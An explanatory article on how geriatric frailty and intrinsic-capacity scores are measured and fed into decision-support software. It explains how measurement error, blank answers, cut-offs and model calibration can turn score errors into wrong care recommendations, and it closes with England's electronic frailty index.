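# Frailty and Intrinsic-Capacity Scores as Inputs to Automated Recommendations for Older People

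## What geriatric assessments measure and how software uses them

A geriatric assessment is a structured examination of an older person's health, abilities and living situation. Clinicians and care services use it to find out what help the person needs. It usually produces at least one number, such as a count of health problems, a level on a scale, or the seconds the person takes to get up and walk. Hospitals, general practices and public funding bodies increasingly enter these numbers into decision-support software, which uses them to recommend, for example, a referral to a physiotherapist, a whole care plan or a budget for help at home.

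Age and a list of diagnoses are a poor guide to an older person's health, although they are much easier to obtain than a geriatric assessment. People of the same age differ widely in how well they withstand illness, as Song, Clarke and colleagues note in *FI-CGA and eFI-CGA in Frailty Care*. In *A standard procedure for creating a frailty index*, Searle, Mitnitski and colleagues (2008) studied 754 people aged 70 or over in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that a count of health problems predicted death even after allowing for age and sex. Diagnoses are a poor guide partly because clinical guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time, and for someone with several diseases the resulting care can be "duplicative, disjointed, and sometimes even harmful", in the words of *Effectiveness of outpatient geriatric evaluation and management intervention on survival*. Diagnoses also don't show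 what a person can still do. One person with heart failure may cook and shop while another cannot get out of a chair alone.

### The comprehensive geriatric assessment

The comprehensive geriatric assessment, the fullest form of examination, is a structured review of a person's medical, functional, mental and social condition, used to produce a care plan. *Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment in the Hospital* (Kumlehn, Brefka and colleagues, 2025) summarises a German guideline that sets a minimum duration of 15 minutes and six essential dimensions: the ability to look after oneself, mobility, cognition (including delirium, a state of acute confusion), mood, nutrition and social situation. Assessors usually split the functional part into activities of daily living, which are basic tasks such as eating, dressing, washing and using the toilet, and instrumental activities of daily living, which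 are the tasks needed to run a household, such as shopping, cooking, handling money and taking medicines.

A comprehensive geriatric assessment is usually the work of a team. *Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment* (Stefanacci, 2026) lists the typical members as a geriatrician, a nurse, a social worker and a pharmacist, but teams vary in practice. *Comprehensive geriatric assessment and management in primary care* (Fulceri, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 primary-care trials and found nurses in 27, geriatricians in 21, social workers in 14 and pharmacists in only 4. The trials also used different tests, and the reviewers concluded that the field lacks shared standards. Software can therefore receive quite different data from two services that both report having done a comprehensive geriatric assessment.

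The team turns its findings into a list of problems, draws up a plan to fit the person, and reviews the plan as things change. Some of the steps from finding to plan are close to mechanical. *How to compensate for frailty?*, a study of colorectal cancer surgery in patients aged 70 or over, lists them in a table. Patients taking five or more medicines get a medication review, and those who need more than 20 seconds for the Timed Up and Go test (rising from a chair, walking a short distance and sitting down again) are referred to a physiotherapist. Other steps need a conversation. NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, describes a small survey of lead researchers in which the ingredients of a successful assessment included team meetings and involving patients and carers in setting goals.

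Comprehensive geriatric assessment modestly benefits older people admitted to hospital. The main evidence is Cochrane's *Comprehensive geriatric assessment for older adults admitted to hospital*, a 2017 review of 29 trials with 13,766 participants in nine countries. Up to a year after admission, patients who had received the assessment were more likely to be alive and in their own homes than patients under usual care. Kumlehn and colleagues put the figures at 59.4% and 56.1%, or about one extra person at home for every 30 assessed. Nursing-home admissions were also lower, at 14.9% compared with 18.6%. The assessment made little or no difference to hospital patients' dependence in everyday activities or to their risk of death (risk ratio 1.00), although Stefanacci lists lower mortality among its benefits and cites the review in support.

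Reviewers grade the strength of the evidence differently. Cochrane rates the findings on living at home and on nursing homes as high-certainty. Käypä hoito's *Comprehensive geriatric assessment for older adults admitted to hospital* (2022), a Finnish evidence summary, grades the evidence B, partly because the trials lacked blinding. This matters somewhat here because the people who help decide whether a patient enters a nursing home may know which care the patient received. The benefit is also less clear in other settings. *Integrated Care Models for Managing and Preventing Frailty* describes five trials in people discharged within 72 hours of an emergency admission, which showed no clear gain on any outcome. For frail people living at home, *Multidisciplinary home-based interventions in adverse events and quality of life* cites a review that found no effect on deaths and only low-certainty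 evidence of fewer unplanned admissions.

All these trials tested assessment as part of a package of care. Kumlehn and colleagues observe that the studies with good results always included a team, treatment planning, the treatment itself and aftercare. The trials therefore do not directly support software that uses the scores without the rest of the package.

### Four kinds of score

Most of the scores measure frailty, a state in which the body has lost so much reserve that a minor illness or a fall can do serious damage. Clinicians broadly agree on that description but not on how to measure frailty, and two approaches have dominated since 2001.

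*Frailty in older adults* (Fried and colleagues, 2001) defines the frailty phenotype as a syndrome with five signs: unintentional weight loss of ten pounds in a year, self-reported exhaustion, weak grip, slow walking and low physical activity. People with three or more signs are classed as frail, those with one or two as pre-frail, and those with none as robust. Fried and colleagues wanted a standard definition that would separate frailty from disability and from having many diseases. In their sample of 5,317 Americans aged 65 and over, 6.9% were frail, and the three conditions overlapped but did not always occur together.

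The frailty index is the number of health deficits a person has, divided by the number assessed:

Frailty index = sum of the person's deficit scores ÷ number of deficits assessed

Someone with 10 deficits out of 40 has an index of 10/40 = 0.25. A deficit can be a symptom, a disease, a disability or an abnormal test result, and it can be scored anywhere from 0 to 1. Searle and colleagues score self-rated health as 0 for "excellent", 0.25 for "very good", and up to 1 for "poor". They allow any set of deficits that meets their criteria. Each deficit must concern health (grey hair does not qualify), generally become more common with age, and not be nearly universal too early, which rules out the long-sightedness that almost everyone has by 55. The deficits must together span several body systems, and there should be at least 30 to 40 of them, because estimates from ten or fewer are unstable.

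The frailty index was designed to be flexible, so researchers can build one from almost any health survey, or from interRAI, a family of standard assessment questionnaires used in home care and residential care. The electronic frailty index applies the same calculation automatically to medical records. Few people score near 1. In the New Haven cohort, 99% of participants scored below about 0.6 at the start and 0.7 at follow-up, so a score of 0.5 is already very high.

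The Clinical Frailty Scale is based on a clinician's overall judgement. Rockwood, Song and colleagues (2005) wanted a tool that would predict outcomes and still be easy to use, and in *A global clinical measure of fitness and frailty in elderly people* they tested a seven-level version on 2,305 older Canadians. The scale now has nine levels. People at level 1 are very fit, those at level 4 are independent but slowed by symptoms, those at level 5 are starting to depend on others for household tasks, and those at level 7 need help with all personal care. Many services treat level 5 as the start of frailty. *To Be Frail or Not to Be Frail* stresses that the scale sums up a clinical encounter and was never a questionnaire, though Dalhousie University's *Clinical Frailty Scale* page now offers a classification tree for inexperienced raters. Level 9 is for people with a life expectancy under six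 months who are not otherwise evidently frail, so software that assumes frailty increases with every level will wrongly rank them as the frailest.

Unlike frailty, intrinsic capacity focuses on what a person still has. The World Health Organization introduced the term in 2015 for all of a person's physical and mental capacities, which it divides into five domains: locomotion, vitality (roughly, energy and nutrition), cognition, psychological capacity, and the senses of sight and hearing. What someone can do also depends on their surroundings, so a stair-rail may help as much as stronger legs. Belloni and Cesari (2019), in *Frailty and Intrinsic Capacity*, explain that the concept was meant for following a person over years and noticing a decline before illness shows, whereas frailty scores are mostly a snapshot. It had no validated measuring tool when they wrote. The main attempt to put it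 into practice is ICOPE, the World Health Organization's programme for screening intrinsic capacity and acting on the result.

### When two instruments disagree

The frailty phenotype and the deficit index can classify the same person differently. A man who has lost twelve pounds without trying, feels that everything is an effort most of the time, and has a weak grip has three signs of the phenotype, which is enough to count as frail. All three are also among the 40 deficits listed by Searle and colleagues, but if nothing else is wrong, his index is only 3/40, or 0.075, well under the 0.2 at which they regard people as approaching frailty. A woman with diabetes, arthritis, high blood pressure, an old stroke and an old heart attack, who needs help with stairs, lifting, shopping, housework and her finances, has an index of 0.25. If her weight, energy, grip, pace and activity are all normal,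 she has no signs of the phenotype. Fourteen of the 40 deficits are about needing help, which Fried and colleagues deliberately kept out of their definition.

*The frailty phenotype and the frailty index* (2014) describes the two instruments as complementary and criticizes the common practice of treating them as substitutes. Kim, Massa and colleagues (2022), in *Variability and agreement of frailty measures and risk of falls, hospital admissions*, measured how much the two disagree by applying both to participants in an Irish study of people aged 50 and over. The table combines their "pre-frail" and "non-frail" groups into "not frail".

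| | Frail on phenotype | Not frail on phenotype | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail on index | 241 | 677 | 918 |
| Not frail on index | 133 | 4,902 | 5,035 |
| Total | 374 | 5,579 | 5,953 |

Of the 1,051 people who were frail on at least one instrument, 241 were frail on both, fewer than a quarter. The "not frail on phenotype" column includes 158 people who were frail on the index but had none of the phenotype's five signs.

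The same counts give the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose the phenotype is the reference assessment, the fuller test used to check a quick screen or an automated score, and the index is the screen. Sensitivity is the share of people with the problem whom the screen flags, here 241 of 374, or 64%. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom the screen clears, here 4,902 of 5,579, or 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the problem, here 241 of 918, or 26%. This value is low because most of the people screened are not frail, so even a 12% error rate among them produces 677 false alarms, more than the 374 true cases. In a geriatric ward where half the patients were frail, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 84%.

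A published accuracy figure for a frailty score always depends on which measure was chosen as the reference, and the phenotype is only one option. When the index is the reference instead, the phenotype has a sensitivity of 26% and a positive predictive value of 64% as a screen.

Kappa measures agreement between two ratings after allowing for chance. The two instruments give the same answer for 86.4% of people in the table, but most of that is the easy agreement that most people are not frail. If the two labels had nothing to do with each other, they would still match 80.2% of the time, given how often each one appears. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the instruments actually achieve:

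Kappa = (0.864 − 0.802) ÷ (1 − 0.802) = about 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39 when they keep all three categories and give partial credit for near misses. Such disagreement is also common with other instruments. In *Prevalence and correlates of frailty in older hypertensive outpatients*, 74 patients were frail on at least one of four measures, and 27 of them were frail on all four.

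Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same person agree. When Kim and colleagues compared classifications from two survey waves about two years apart, kappa was 0.60 for the frailty index and 0.37 for the phenotype. Some of the disagreement must reflect real changes in people's health, so these figures understate the instruments' reliability, but a phenotype label based on one visit is clearly too unreliable to store in a record with confidence. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular use of a score. For example, good evidence that the frailty index predicts death does not show that it identifies the people a physiotherapist can help.

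### From the person to the recommendation

Between an older person and a piece of automated advice lies a chain of steps:

observation → item answers → score → cut-off → rule or model → recommendation → action

Errors and gaps can enter at each stage. During the observation, a nurse may see the person on an unusually bad day, or may not see the person at all. In the Irish study, 30% of participants had no phenotype score at the first wave, compared with 61% of those who later died or dropped out. People in this second group were also in worse health to begin with.

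Item answers go wrong when someone misremembers or when the coding is unclear. In Searle and colleagues' paper, for example, the text counts a score of 24 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, as no deficit, but the table of items gives the same score a value of 0.25. A programmer who works from the table will therefore get an index for that person that is 0.25/40, or about 0.006, higher than one who works from the text. This matters only if the person's index is very close to a cut-off. The table also has no value for a score of exactly 10.

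Blank answers distort the score more. If an assessor finds 10 deficits and leaves 8 of the 40 items unanswered, software that treats a blank as "no problem" gives 10/40, or 0.25, while software that divides by the items answered gives 10/32, or 0.31. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the eight missing answers. *Dynamic frailty and depressive symptoms in relation to incident stroke* divides by the items answered and computes no index for anyone with less than 80% of the items. It classes people above 0.25 as frail, so this person would count as frail under its method but not if blanks were treated as "no problem".

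The cut-off is the score at which the recommendation changes, and moving it can matter more than measurement error. *Comparing two frailty concepts among older people with intellectual disabilities* applies three sets of published cut-offs to the same index in the same 838 people. The number classified as frail was 212 with the cut-off above 0.35, 405 at 0.25, and 518 at 0.21.

A rule then sets what should happen to people who score above the cutoff. Belloni and Cesari are particularly worried about this step. They write that geriatricians meant a finding of frailty to lead to a full assessment, but other services now use it as a reason to exclude people from treatment. The score may be accurate in both cases, so better measurement, which can correct a wrong score, would not correct a wrong rule.

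Action is the last link, and it can fail even when the advice is sound, because no physiotherapist is available or the person does not want one. Somebody may also notice at this stage that the advice is wrong. Whether that helps depends on whether the person or the clinician can see the answers behind the score and get them changed, and on whether anyone can override the software's result. A system with no means of correction has a third fault, which lets an ordinary error in an item answer persist.

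### Three kinds of software

The simplest way for software to use a score is to apply a fixed rule. The colorectal table is already such a rule, and a programmer could write it in a dozen lines of code. The same answers always give the same advice, and anyone who can read the rule can check or dispute it. But fixed rules are rigid, so a patient who takes 21 seconds to rise and walk gets a referral while one who takes 19 does not.

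A statistical prediction model weights many inputs by how they were associated with an outcome in past data and returns a probability, such as the chance of dying or entering a care home within a year. Someone must then add a cut-off and a rule to turn the probability into advice. For older people with fractures, Kumlehn and colleagues report that the comprehensive geriatric assessment helps most when vulnerability is only moderately raised and the patient was managing fairly well before the injury. A rule that prioritises the patients at highest risk could therefore miss those who would benefit most, even if the model ranks risk correctly.

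Language models, the newest of the three, generate text from patterns learnt from very large amounts of writing. They can use the scores and a nurse's free-text notes to write a whole care plan, including facts that the questionnaires don't cover, such as a daughter who is about to move away. But they have no written cut-offs, and they can produce a fluent plan from an assessment with half the items blank without flagging the missing items. Correcting an error is also harder, because a language model given the corrected assessment writes a new plan, and parts unrelated to the correction may change for no reason that anyone can trace. When an assessor corrects an answer and reruns a fixed rule, only the advice that depended on that answer changes.

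## How an error in a score becomes a wrong recommendation

Every score from a geriatric assessment is a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a person would get over many repeats of the same assessment in the same state of health. Nobody can observe the true score, but researchers can estimate the typical size of the error and, from that, the chance that the error puts someone on the wrong side of a cut-off.

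### How large the error is

The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's observed score and their true score. It depends on the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely scores vary from person to person, and on the reliability, which for a numerical score is the share of that variation that comes from real differences between people:

Standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

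On a scale with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.80, the standard error is 10 × √0.20, or 4.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of observed scores fall within 4.5 points of the true score, and 95% fall within 8.8 points. Errors of this size occur even though a reliability of 0.80 is good by the usual conventions.

Comparing two assessments of the same person is harder, because both contain an error. The smallest detectable change is the difference that measurement error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

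Smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The smallest change that can be reliably distinguished from measurement error here is 12.4 points, so a woman whose score worsens by 10 points between January and June may not have changed at all. *How much habituation is enough*, a paper on behavioural research that uses the same two formulas, warns that retest differences can average 20% even when reliability is 0.9 or higher.

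Stolz, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of the Frailty Index Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, measured the error of the frailty index. A survey agency interviewed 426 Austrians aged 70 or over every two weeks, up to seven times, and the researchers recalculated a 44-item index from each interview. Reliability was 0.88 and the standard error was 0.046. The smallest detectable change was 0.127, or between five and six deficits. Earlier researchers had put the smallest change that matters in practice at 0.04 to 0.08, so an older person can get noticeably worse while the index changes by no more than measurement error could explain.

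Some of the fluctuation in scores probably reflected real changes in people's condition, because many of the questions asked about the previous two weeks. But when a service sets a year's support from a single assessment, an unusually bad two weeks can lead to the wrong support just as a misheard answer can.

The error was also larger in frailer people. The standard error was 0.062 among those who started at 0.20 or above, compared with 0.037 for the rest. Reliability was nevertheless higher in the frailer group, at 0.80 compared with 0.65, because frail people differ more from one another and the same formula gives a higher value when people differ more. A care service that wants to know how far to trust one client's score should therefore ask for the standard error, preferably measured in people like that client. It may be higher in hospital patients than in people at home. Stolz and colleagues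 quote a standard error of 0.06 from *Reproducibility and responsiveness of the Frailty Index and Frailty Phenotype*, for 80 stable patients retested after three months.

### Close to the cut-off

Suppose a service refers people who score 60 or more on the scale with a 10-point SD, and a man's true score is 63. He misses the referral whenever his measured score is more than 3 points too low. Three points is 0.67 standard errors, so if errors follow a bell curve, 25% of assessments would put him below the cutoff. The figure would be about 2% if his true score were 69 and 50% if it were exactly 60.

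The frailty index behaves similarly. With the Austrian standard error, someone whose true index is 0.23 would score below a cut-off of 0.20 about 26% of the time, or 31% with the larger error that applies to frail people. Stolz and colleagues found that 11% to 18% of participants crossed the 0.20 cut-off between consecutive interviews.

A longer test narrows the range around the cutoff where misclassification is likely, but doesn't eliminate it. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* simulated examinations with a pass mark of 50%. With 300 questions, far more than a frail person could complete, candidates whose true level was 45% passed 9% of the time, and nearly half of those exactly at the pass mark failed. Candidates far from the pass mark were almost never misclassified, even with 50 questions.

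So far the true score has been known, but in practice software has only the observed score. This makes the problem worse when the cut-off is well above the average. Suppose that true scores follow a bell curve around 50 and that a woman's observed score is 63. Many more people have true scores a little below 63 than a little above it, so her result probably includes some upward error. The best estimate of her true score is 50 + 0.80 × 13, or 60.4, with a typical error of 4 points. Although her observed score is three points above the cut-off of 60, there is about a 46% chance that her true score is below it. A fixed rule would still refer her, and a language model given only the number 63 would have no more information about the error than the rule has.

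### Blank answers

Missing answers can do more damage than ordinary measurement error. Suppose a woman has 10 of the 40 deficits in a frailty index, and the assessor leaves 8 items blank, including 4 for deficits she has. The record shows 6 deficits among 32 answers, and her index depends on how the software handles the blanks.

| Treatment of the 8 blanks | Calculation | Frailty index |
|---|---|---|
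| Fill in the true answers | 10 ÷ 40 | 0.25 |
| Drop them | 6 ÷ 32 | 0.19 |
| Count them as absent | 6 ÷ 40 | 0.15 |
| Count them as deficits | 14 ÷ 40 | 0.35 |

With a cut-off of 0.20 she is frail, but she scores as not frail whether the blank items are dropped or counted as absent deficits. Dropping them is fair only if unanswered items are deficits about as often as answered ones. Here half of the unanswered items are deficits, compared with 19% of the answered ones. The 80% minimum for answered items, which *Grip strength in the association between frailty and new-onset depression* also uses, would not exclude her score, because exactly 80% of her items are answered. A second assessment does not help if the same items stay blank.

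People who cannot complete frailty tests are often frail. Davidson, Emmence and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing frailty amongst older people admitted to hospital in a low-income setting*, tried to apply the frailty phenotype to 308 inpatients in northern Tanzania. Only 71 managed the walking test, and the researchers could not classify frailty in 159 patients, just over half. Those 159 were older than the rest and much more disabled, with a median of 6 on the Clinical Frailty Scale compared with 4. Acute illness was the main reason for the missing data. In an earlier community study, *The prevalence and characteristics of frailty by frailty phenotype in rural Tanzania*, participants had also had a comprehensive geriatric assessment, which showed that 36 of the 39 people with missing phenotype data were frail.

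The pattern also appears in richer countries. *Missing data approaches in longitudinal studies of aging* found that 14.8% of participants in a large American study lacked data for at least one part of the frailty phenotype, and that these people more often lived in residential care or used mobility devices. *Inferring and predicting Fried physical frailty phenotype deficits* (2025) found that in two other surveys, people with all five measurements had a lower risk of death than people with missing measurements, by 53% in one survey and 81% in the other. A missing walking test is therefore itself a sign of poor health, and software that ignores it loses that information.

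In other cases a blank is reassuring. A doctor may order a memory test only for patients who seem forgetful, so a missing result suggests that nobody was worried. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) calls this selective measurement, meaning that the decision to record something depends on the patient's condition. No single way of handling blanks suits both the walking test and the memory test, and missing diagnosis codes in medical records raise the same problem.

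Researchers often fill gaps by imputation, which estimates each missing answer from the answers that are present. This can help, but it can also add errors. Pridham and Rutenberg (2020), in *The Frailty Index, Missing Data, and Imputation*, deleted known answers at random from an American health survey and tried to recover them. The default methods of a standard imputation technique pushed the frailty index above its true value and made it worse at predicting death. Real gaps are harder to fill than random ones because they cluster in sicker people. *Machine Learning-Based Frailty Prediction and Classification in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a review of 14 studies, found many different methods of handling missing data and little justification for any of them.

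### Noise and bias

Random errors fall in both directions and average out over many measurements, but systematic errors remain because they push every result the same way. *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* (Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley, 2010) gives the example of blood pressure, which varies randomly over the day but reads consistently wrong if the cuff is the wrong size. Averaging ten readings removes most of the daily variation but none of the error from the cuff. The blanks in the frailty index also cause systematic error, so averaging repeated scores does not remove it.

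It is easy to assume that random error also cancels out when researchers study thousands of people. It does cancel in the average score. It does not cancel in the link between the score and an outcome, which it weakens. Hutcheon and colleagues show this with four imaginary patients whose heart-muscle mass rises by exactly 1.00 unit for each unit of blood pressure. Random errors of 10 units in the blood-pressure readings reduce the apparent slope to 0.71, and errors of 20 units reduce it to 0.38. The errors spread the readings further apart while the hearts stay the same, so each unit of difference between readings corresponds to a smaller difference between hearts. For a straight-line relationship the general rule is:

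Observed slope = true slope × reliability

A score with a reliability of 0.80 appears to have an effect a fifth smaller than its true effect. Hutcheon and colleagues cite a study of home blood-pressure readings in which each extra unit was associated with a 2.0% higher risk of cardiovascular disease when researchers used one reading per person, and a 3.5% higher risk when they used the average of eight. A larger sample only makes the estimate "more precisely wrong", in their phrase, so a model trained on a million hasty frailty assessments would still underestimate the effect of frailty.

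### Careful assessments and hurried ones

Discrimination and calibration are two properties of a prediction model that matter for recommendations. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk. Researchers usually report it as a c-statistic, which is the chance that someone who goes on to have the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than someone who does not. A c-statistic of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk have the outcome.

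Random and systematic errors affect discrimination and calibration differently. Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, simulated a model that predicts diabetes from body mass index, and added the kinds of error found in self-reported height and weight. The worst random error cut the c-statistic from 0.69 to 0.55 in men and from 0.72 to 0.63 in women. When the reliability of both height and weight was above 0.8, the loss was under 0.02. Systematic error hardly affected the ranking but worsened calibration. If every man under-reported his weight by 3 kg, the average predicted risk fell by 1.4 percentage points, in a group where about 9% developed diabetes.

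The effect of a uniform shift like that depends on how the clinic uses the score. A falls clinic that invites the 100 highest-risk people on its list would invite almost the same people as before, but if it invited everyone above a fixed cut-off, it would leave some of them out. If just one assessor on a team scores too leniently, the shift is no longer uniform, and that assessor's clients also rank lower than they should.

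Predictions can also go wrong when the amount of error in the scores changes between a model's development and its use. Suppose researchers build a model from hour-long assessments by trained nurses, and a busy clinic then enters results from ten-minute assessments. In the nurses' data, a 10-point difference between two people was nearly always real, so the model gives it a large weight. The hurried assessments produce many 10-point differences by chance, but the model gives these the same weight, so its predictions become too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low.

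Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated what happens when a model's single predictor is measured differently in use than in development. When the measurements were noisier in use, the c-statistic fell on average from 0.745 to 0.655, and the calibration slope, which should be 1, fell to 0.38. At that slope, in a population where half the people have the outcome, about 68% of those given a risk of 88% would have it, as would about 32% of those given a risk of 12%. When the noise was the same in both settings, calibration stayed correct because the model's weights already accounted for it. When the measurements were more precise in use than in development, the model ranked people better, but the slope rose to about 3.1, meaning the predicted risks were too close to the average. A clinic that improves its assessments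 can therefore worsen the calibration of a model developed with noisier ones.

These simulations are severe, because random error made up at least half of the variation in the measurements in the noisier settings, compared with about an eighth for the frailty index in Austria. A model that uses the whole index should lose much less performance, although one that relies on a single timed walk or a one-off phenotype label could come closer to the simulated losses. The two-predictor models also lost less performance when one predictor was measured consistently.

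Measurement error is a particular concern in geriatric assessment, because many of its items rest on judgement. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists the clinician's experience and background among the reasons a model performs differently from place to place. Introducing the software can also change the measurements. Luijken and colleagues point out that doctors who know which predictors a model uses may measure them more carefully in patients they already suspect of having the disease.

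A later simulation study, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022), examined the move from validation to everyday use for models that predict when an event will happen. Depending on how measurement differed between the two settings, a counterpart of the c-statistic fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58. In the worst cases, the predictions were less accurate than giving everybody the average risk. A model can therefore pass a validation study and still do harm in a clinic that measures the predictors differently.

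### Whether errors compound

When software combines several instruments, as Australia's home-care assessment does with eleven, the way it combines them determines whether their errors accumulate.

In a sum or an average, independent errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. Suppose eleven instruments each have a standard error of 4.5 points. The standard error of their sum is 4.5 × √11, or about 15 points, rather than the 49.5 points that adding the standard errors would give. The standard error of their average is only about 1.4 points. The frailty index gets much of its reliability from averaging 40 or so rough items.

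Errors cancel less if they have a common cause. One tired assessor may fill in all eleven forms, or one daughter may answer every question for her father and understate his difficulties each time. If the errors of any two instruments have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the average is about 2.7 points, twice what it would be with independent errors. Adding more instruments of the same kind would never bring it below 2.4.

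Errors accumulate when every step must be right. If a recommendation depends on eleven independent steps, each correct 90% of the time, all eleven are correct only 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). If the errors share a cause, that percentage is higher, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer people. The 31% also assumes that any mistake makes the recommendation wrong, but many do not, such as an error in the score of someone far above the cut-off.

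When a rule refers anyone who fails at least one of several tests, each added test produces more false alarms. With five independent tests that each correctly clear 90% of healthy people, 41% of healthy people fail at least one and get a referral they do not need.

Examinations are a real example of a rule with several separate hurdles. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analysed 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three examinations. Each examination had a reliability above 0.75, but the kappa for agreement between the overall result and the students' estimated true competence was only 0.49. Combining the examinations explains only part of this low agreement. Only seven students failed, and kappa tends to be low when one outcome is rare. Kappa was also low for the separate examinations.

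The resits are perhaps more instructive for care services. Students could retake each examination twice, and the researchers estimated that this let about half of the unqualified candidates pass, since an error in their favour on any attempt was enough. A service that reassesses only people who already receive support has the opposite problem. At each review, some of them lose support because of an error, while people wrongly turned away at the first assessment are not reassessed.

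Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, counted how many people fall close to a cut-off when a test sets a separate one on each of its scales. With one scale, about 9% of simulated people were within a fifth of an SD of the cut-off, which the researchers defined as "unreliably classified". The share was 16% with two unrelated scales and 10% with two closely related ones, and it could reach 25% with four scales. A person close to a cut-off can still be classified correctly, so these figures are not error rates. Geriatric instruments overlap in what they measure, so their figures should be lower than those for unrelated scales.

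### Predicting an outcome and helping someone avoid it

Much of the reputation of frailty scores comes from how well they predict death and hospital admission. In the Austrian study, each 0.01 increase in the frailty index was associated with 11% higher odds of dying within a year, after adjusting for age, though only 11 participants died. Figures like this show who is at risk under the care people already receive. To recommend something, a service needs an estimate of how much accepting it would change the person's risk.

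Ranking people by risk can give the opposite order to ranking them by how much an intervention would help them. Suppose a home-visiting programme would reduce one man's risk of hospital admission from 60% to 58%, because his heart failure is too advanced for the visits to do much, and his neighbour's from 30% to 18%. A model that predicts risk would rank the first man higher. Giving ten places to people like him would prevent 0.2 admissions on average, while giving them to people like his neighbour would prevent 1.2.

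It is hard to tell from past records alone who benefits from a type of care, because they show how each person did only under the care they actually got. The records can also mislead. If a hospital has always sent its frailest patients to a specialist ward, and the ward works, the records will show those patients doing fairly well. A model trained on the records might then rate similar patients as low-risk, and a rule based on it would send them elsewhere. Statisticians call an estimate of how a person would do under a given type of care a prediction under intervention, and *Risk-based decision making* (2023) addresses how to define it for decisions made in sequence. The most direct evidence of who benefits comes from randomised trials that report results separately for people with low, middling and high scores. The German finding that fracture patients with moderately raised vulnerability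 gain most from a comprehensive assessment is a claim about how benefit varies with score.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Missed and unnecessary referrals rarely do equal harm. A frail woman who misses a physiotherapy referral may fall and break a hip, while a fit woman who gets one loses an afternoon and takes up an appointment. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right cut-off depends on how much harm each does. *Assessment of the required performance*, on tests for intestinal worms, gives an example of a rule that sets a limit for each error. For decisions about scaling back mass treatment, the rule allows a 25% chance of treating a population unnecessarily but only a 5% chance of stopping too soon.

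For a single person, a referral is worthwhile when the chance that they need it exceeds

Cost of an unnecessary referral ÷ (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed one)

If a missed referral is four times as bad as an unnecessary one, this comes to 1 ÷ 5, and the service should refer anyone with more than a 20% chance of needing help. Suppose that, on the earlier scale with an average of 50, an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.80, people whose true score is above 60 need the referral. The best cut-off for the observed score is then about 58.3. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is 62.5.

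A different use of the same score can also reverse which mistake is worse. When a hospital uses a high frailty score to rule out an operation, the use that worries Belloni and Cesari, labelling a fit person as frail may be worse than missing a frail one. If it is four times as harmful, the cut-off should rise to about 66.7. A hospital that used the physiotherapy service's cut-off of 58.3 would refuse surgery to many people who could have withstood it, even if it had measured everyone just as carefully.

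## The electronic frailty index: a score built from incomplete records

The electronic frailty index (eFI), introduced in 2016, applies the deficit count to records that general practices in England already keep, so a practice can score all its patients aged 65 and over without examining them. Every general practice in England now has access to it, according to *The Electronic Frailty Index*, a summary by ARC Yorkshire and Humber, the research group that led the work.

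The electronic frailty index (eFI) applies a fixed rule to the standard codes that doctors and nurses use to record diagnoses, symptoms and test results. The software searches each patient's record for about 2,000 of these codes, which the developers grouped into 36 deficits. Most of the deficits are diseases, such as diabetes, arthritis and heart failure. Others are symptoms, such as dizziness, or circumstances, such as being housebound. Polypharmacy depends on prescriptions and counts as present when a patient takes five or more medicines. Every deficit has the same weight and is either present or absent, so the eFI is the number of deficits found divided by 36.

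The developers divided the scores into four categories. The shares below come from the 207,814 patients aged 65 to 95 whose records they used to build the index.

| Category | eFI | Number of deficits | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0 to 0.12 | 0 to 4 | 50% |
| Mild frailty | above 0.12, up to 0.24 | 5 to 8 | 35% |
| Moderate frailty | above 0.24, up to 0.36 | 9 to 12 | 12% |
| Severe frailty | above 0.36 | 13 or more | 3% |

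The developers based these cut-offs on how scores were distributed among their patients, not on what patients at each level need. They took 0.49, the score that 99% of those patients fell below, and split the range beneath it into four roughly equal bands. In the second set of records, which they used to check the index, the equivalent score was 0.42. The same method would have put the cut-offs there at about 0.105, 0.21 and 0.315, so a patient with eight deficits would have counted as moderately rather than mildly frail.

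### From a score to a diagnosis

From 1 July 2017, the national contract for general practice required practices to identify frailty routinely in patients aged 65 and over, as NHS England's *Supporting routine frailty identification and frailty through the GP Contract 2017/2018* explains. The underlying regulation, *Patients living with frailty*, requires practices to use the eFI "or any other appropriate assessment tool". Patients with severe frailty must receive a clinical review with a yearly check of their medicines and, where appropriate, a conversation about recent falls. For moderate frailty, a practice only has to consider a medicines review, according to NHS England's *Electronic Frailty Index*, a Q&A page for doctors. The contract set no such duties for mild frailty.

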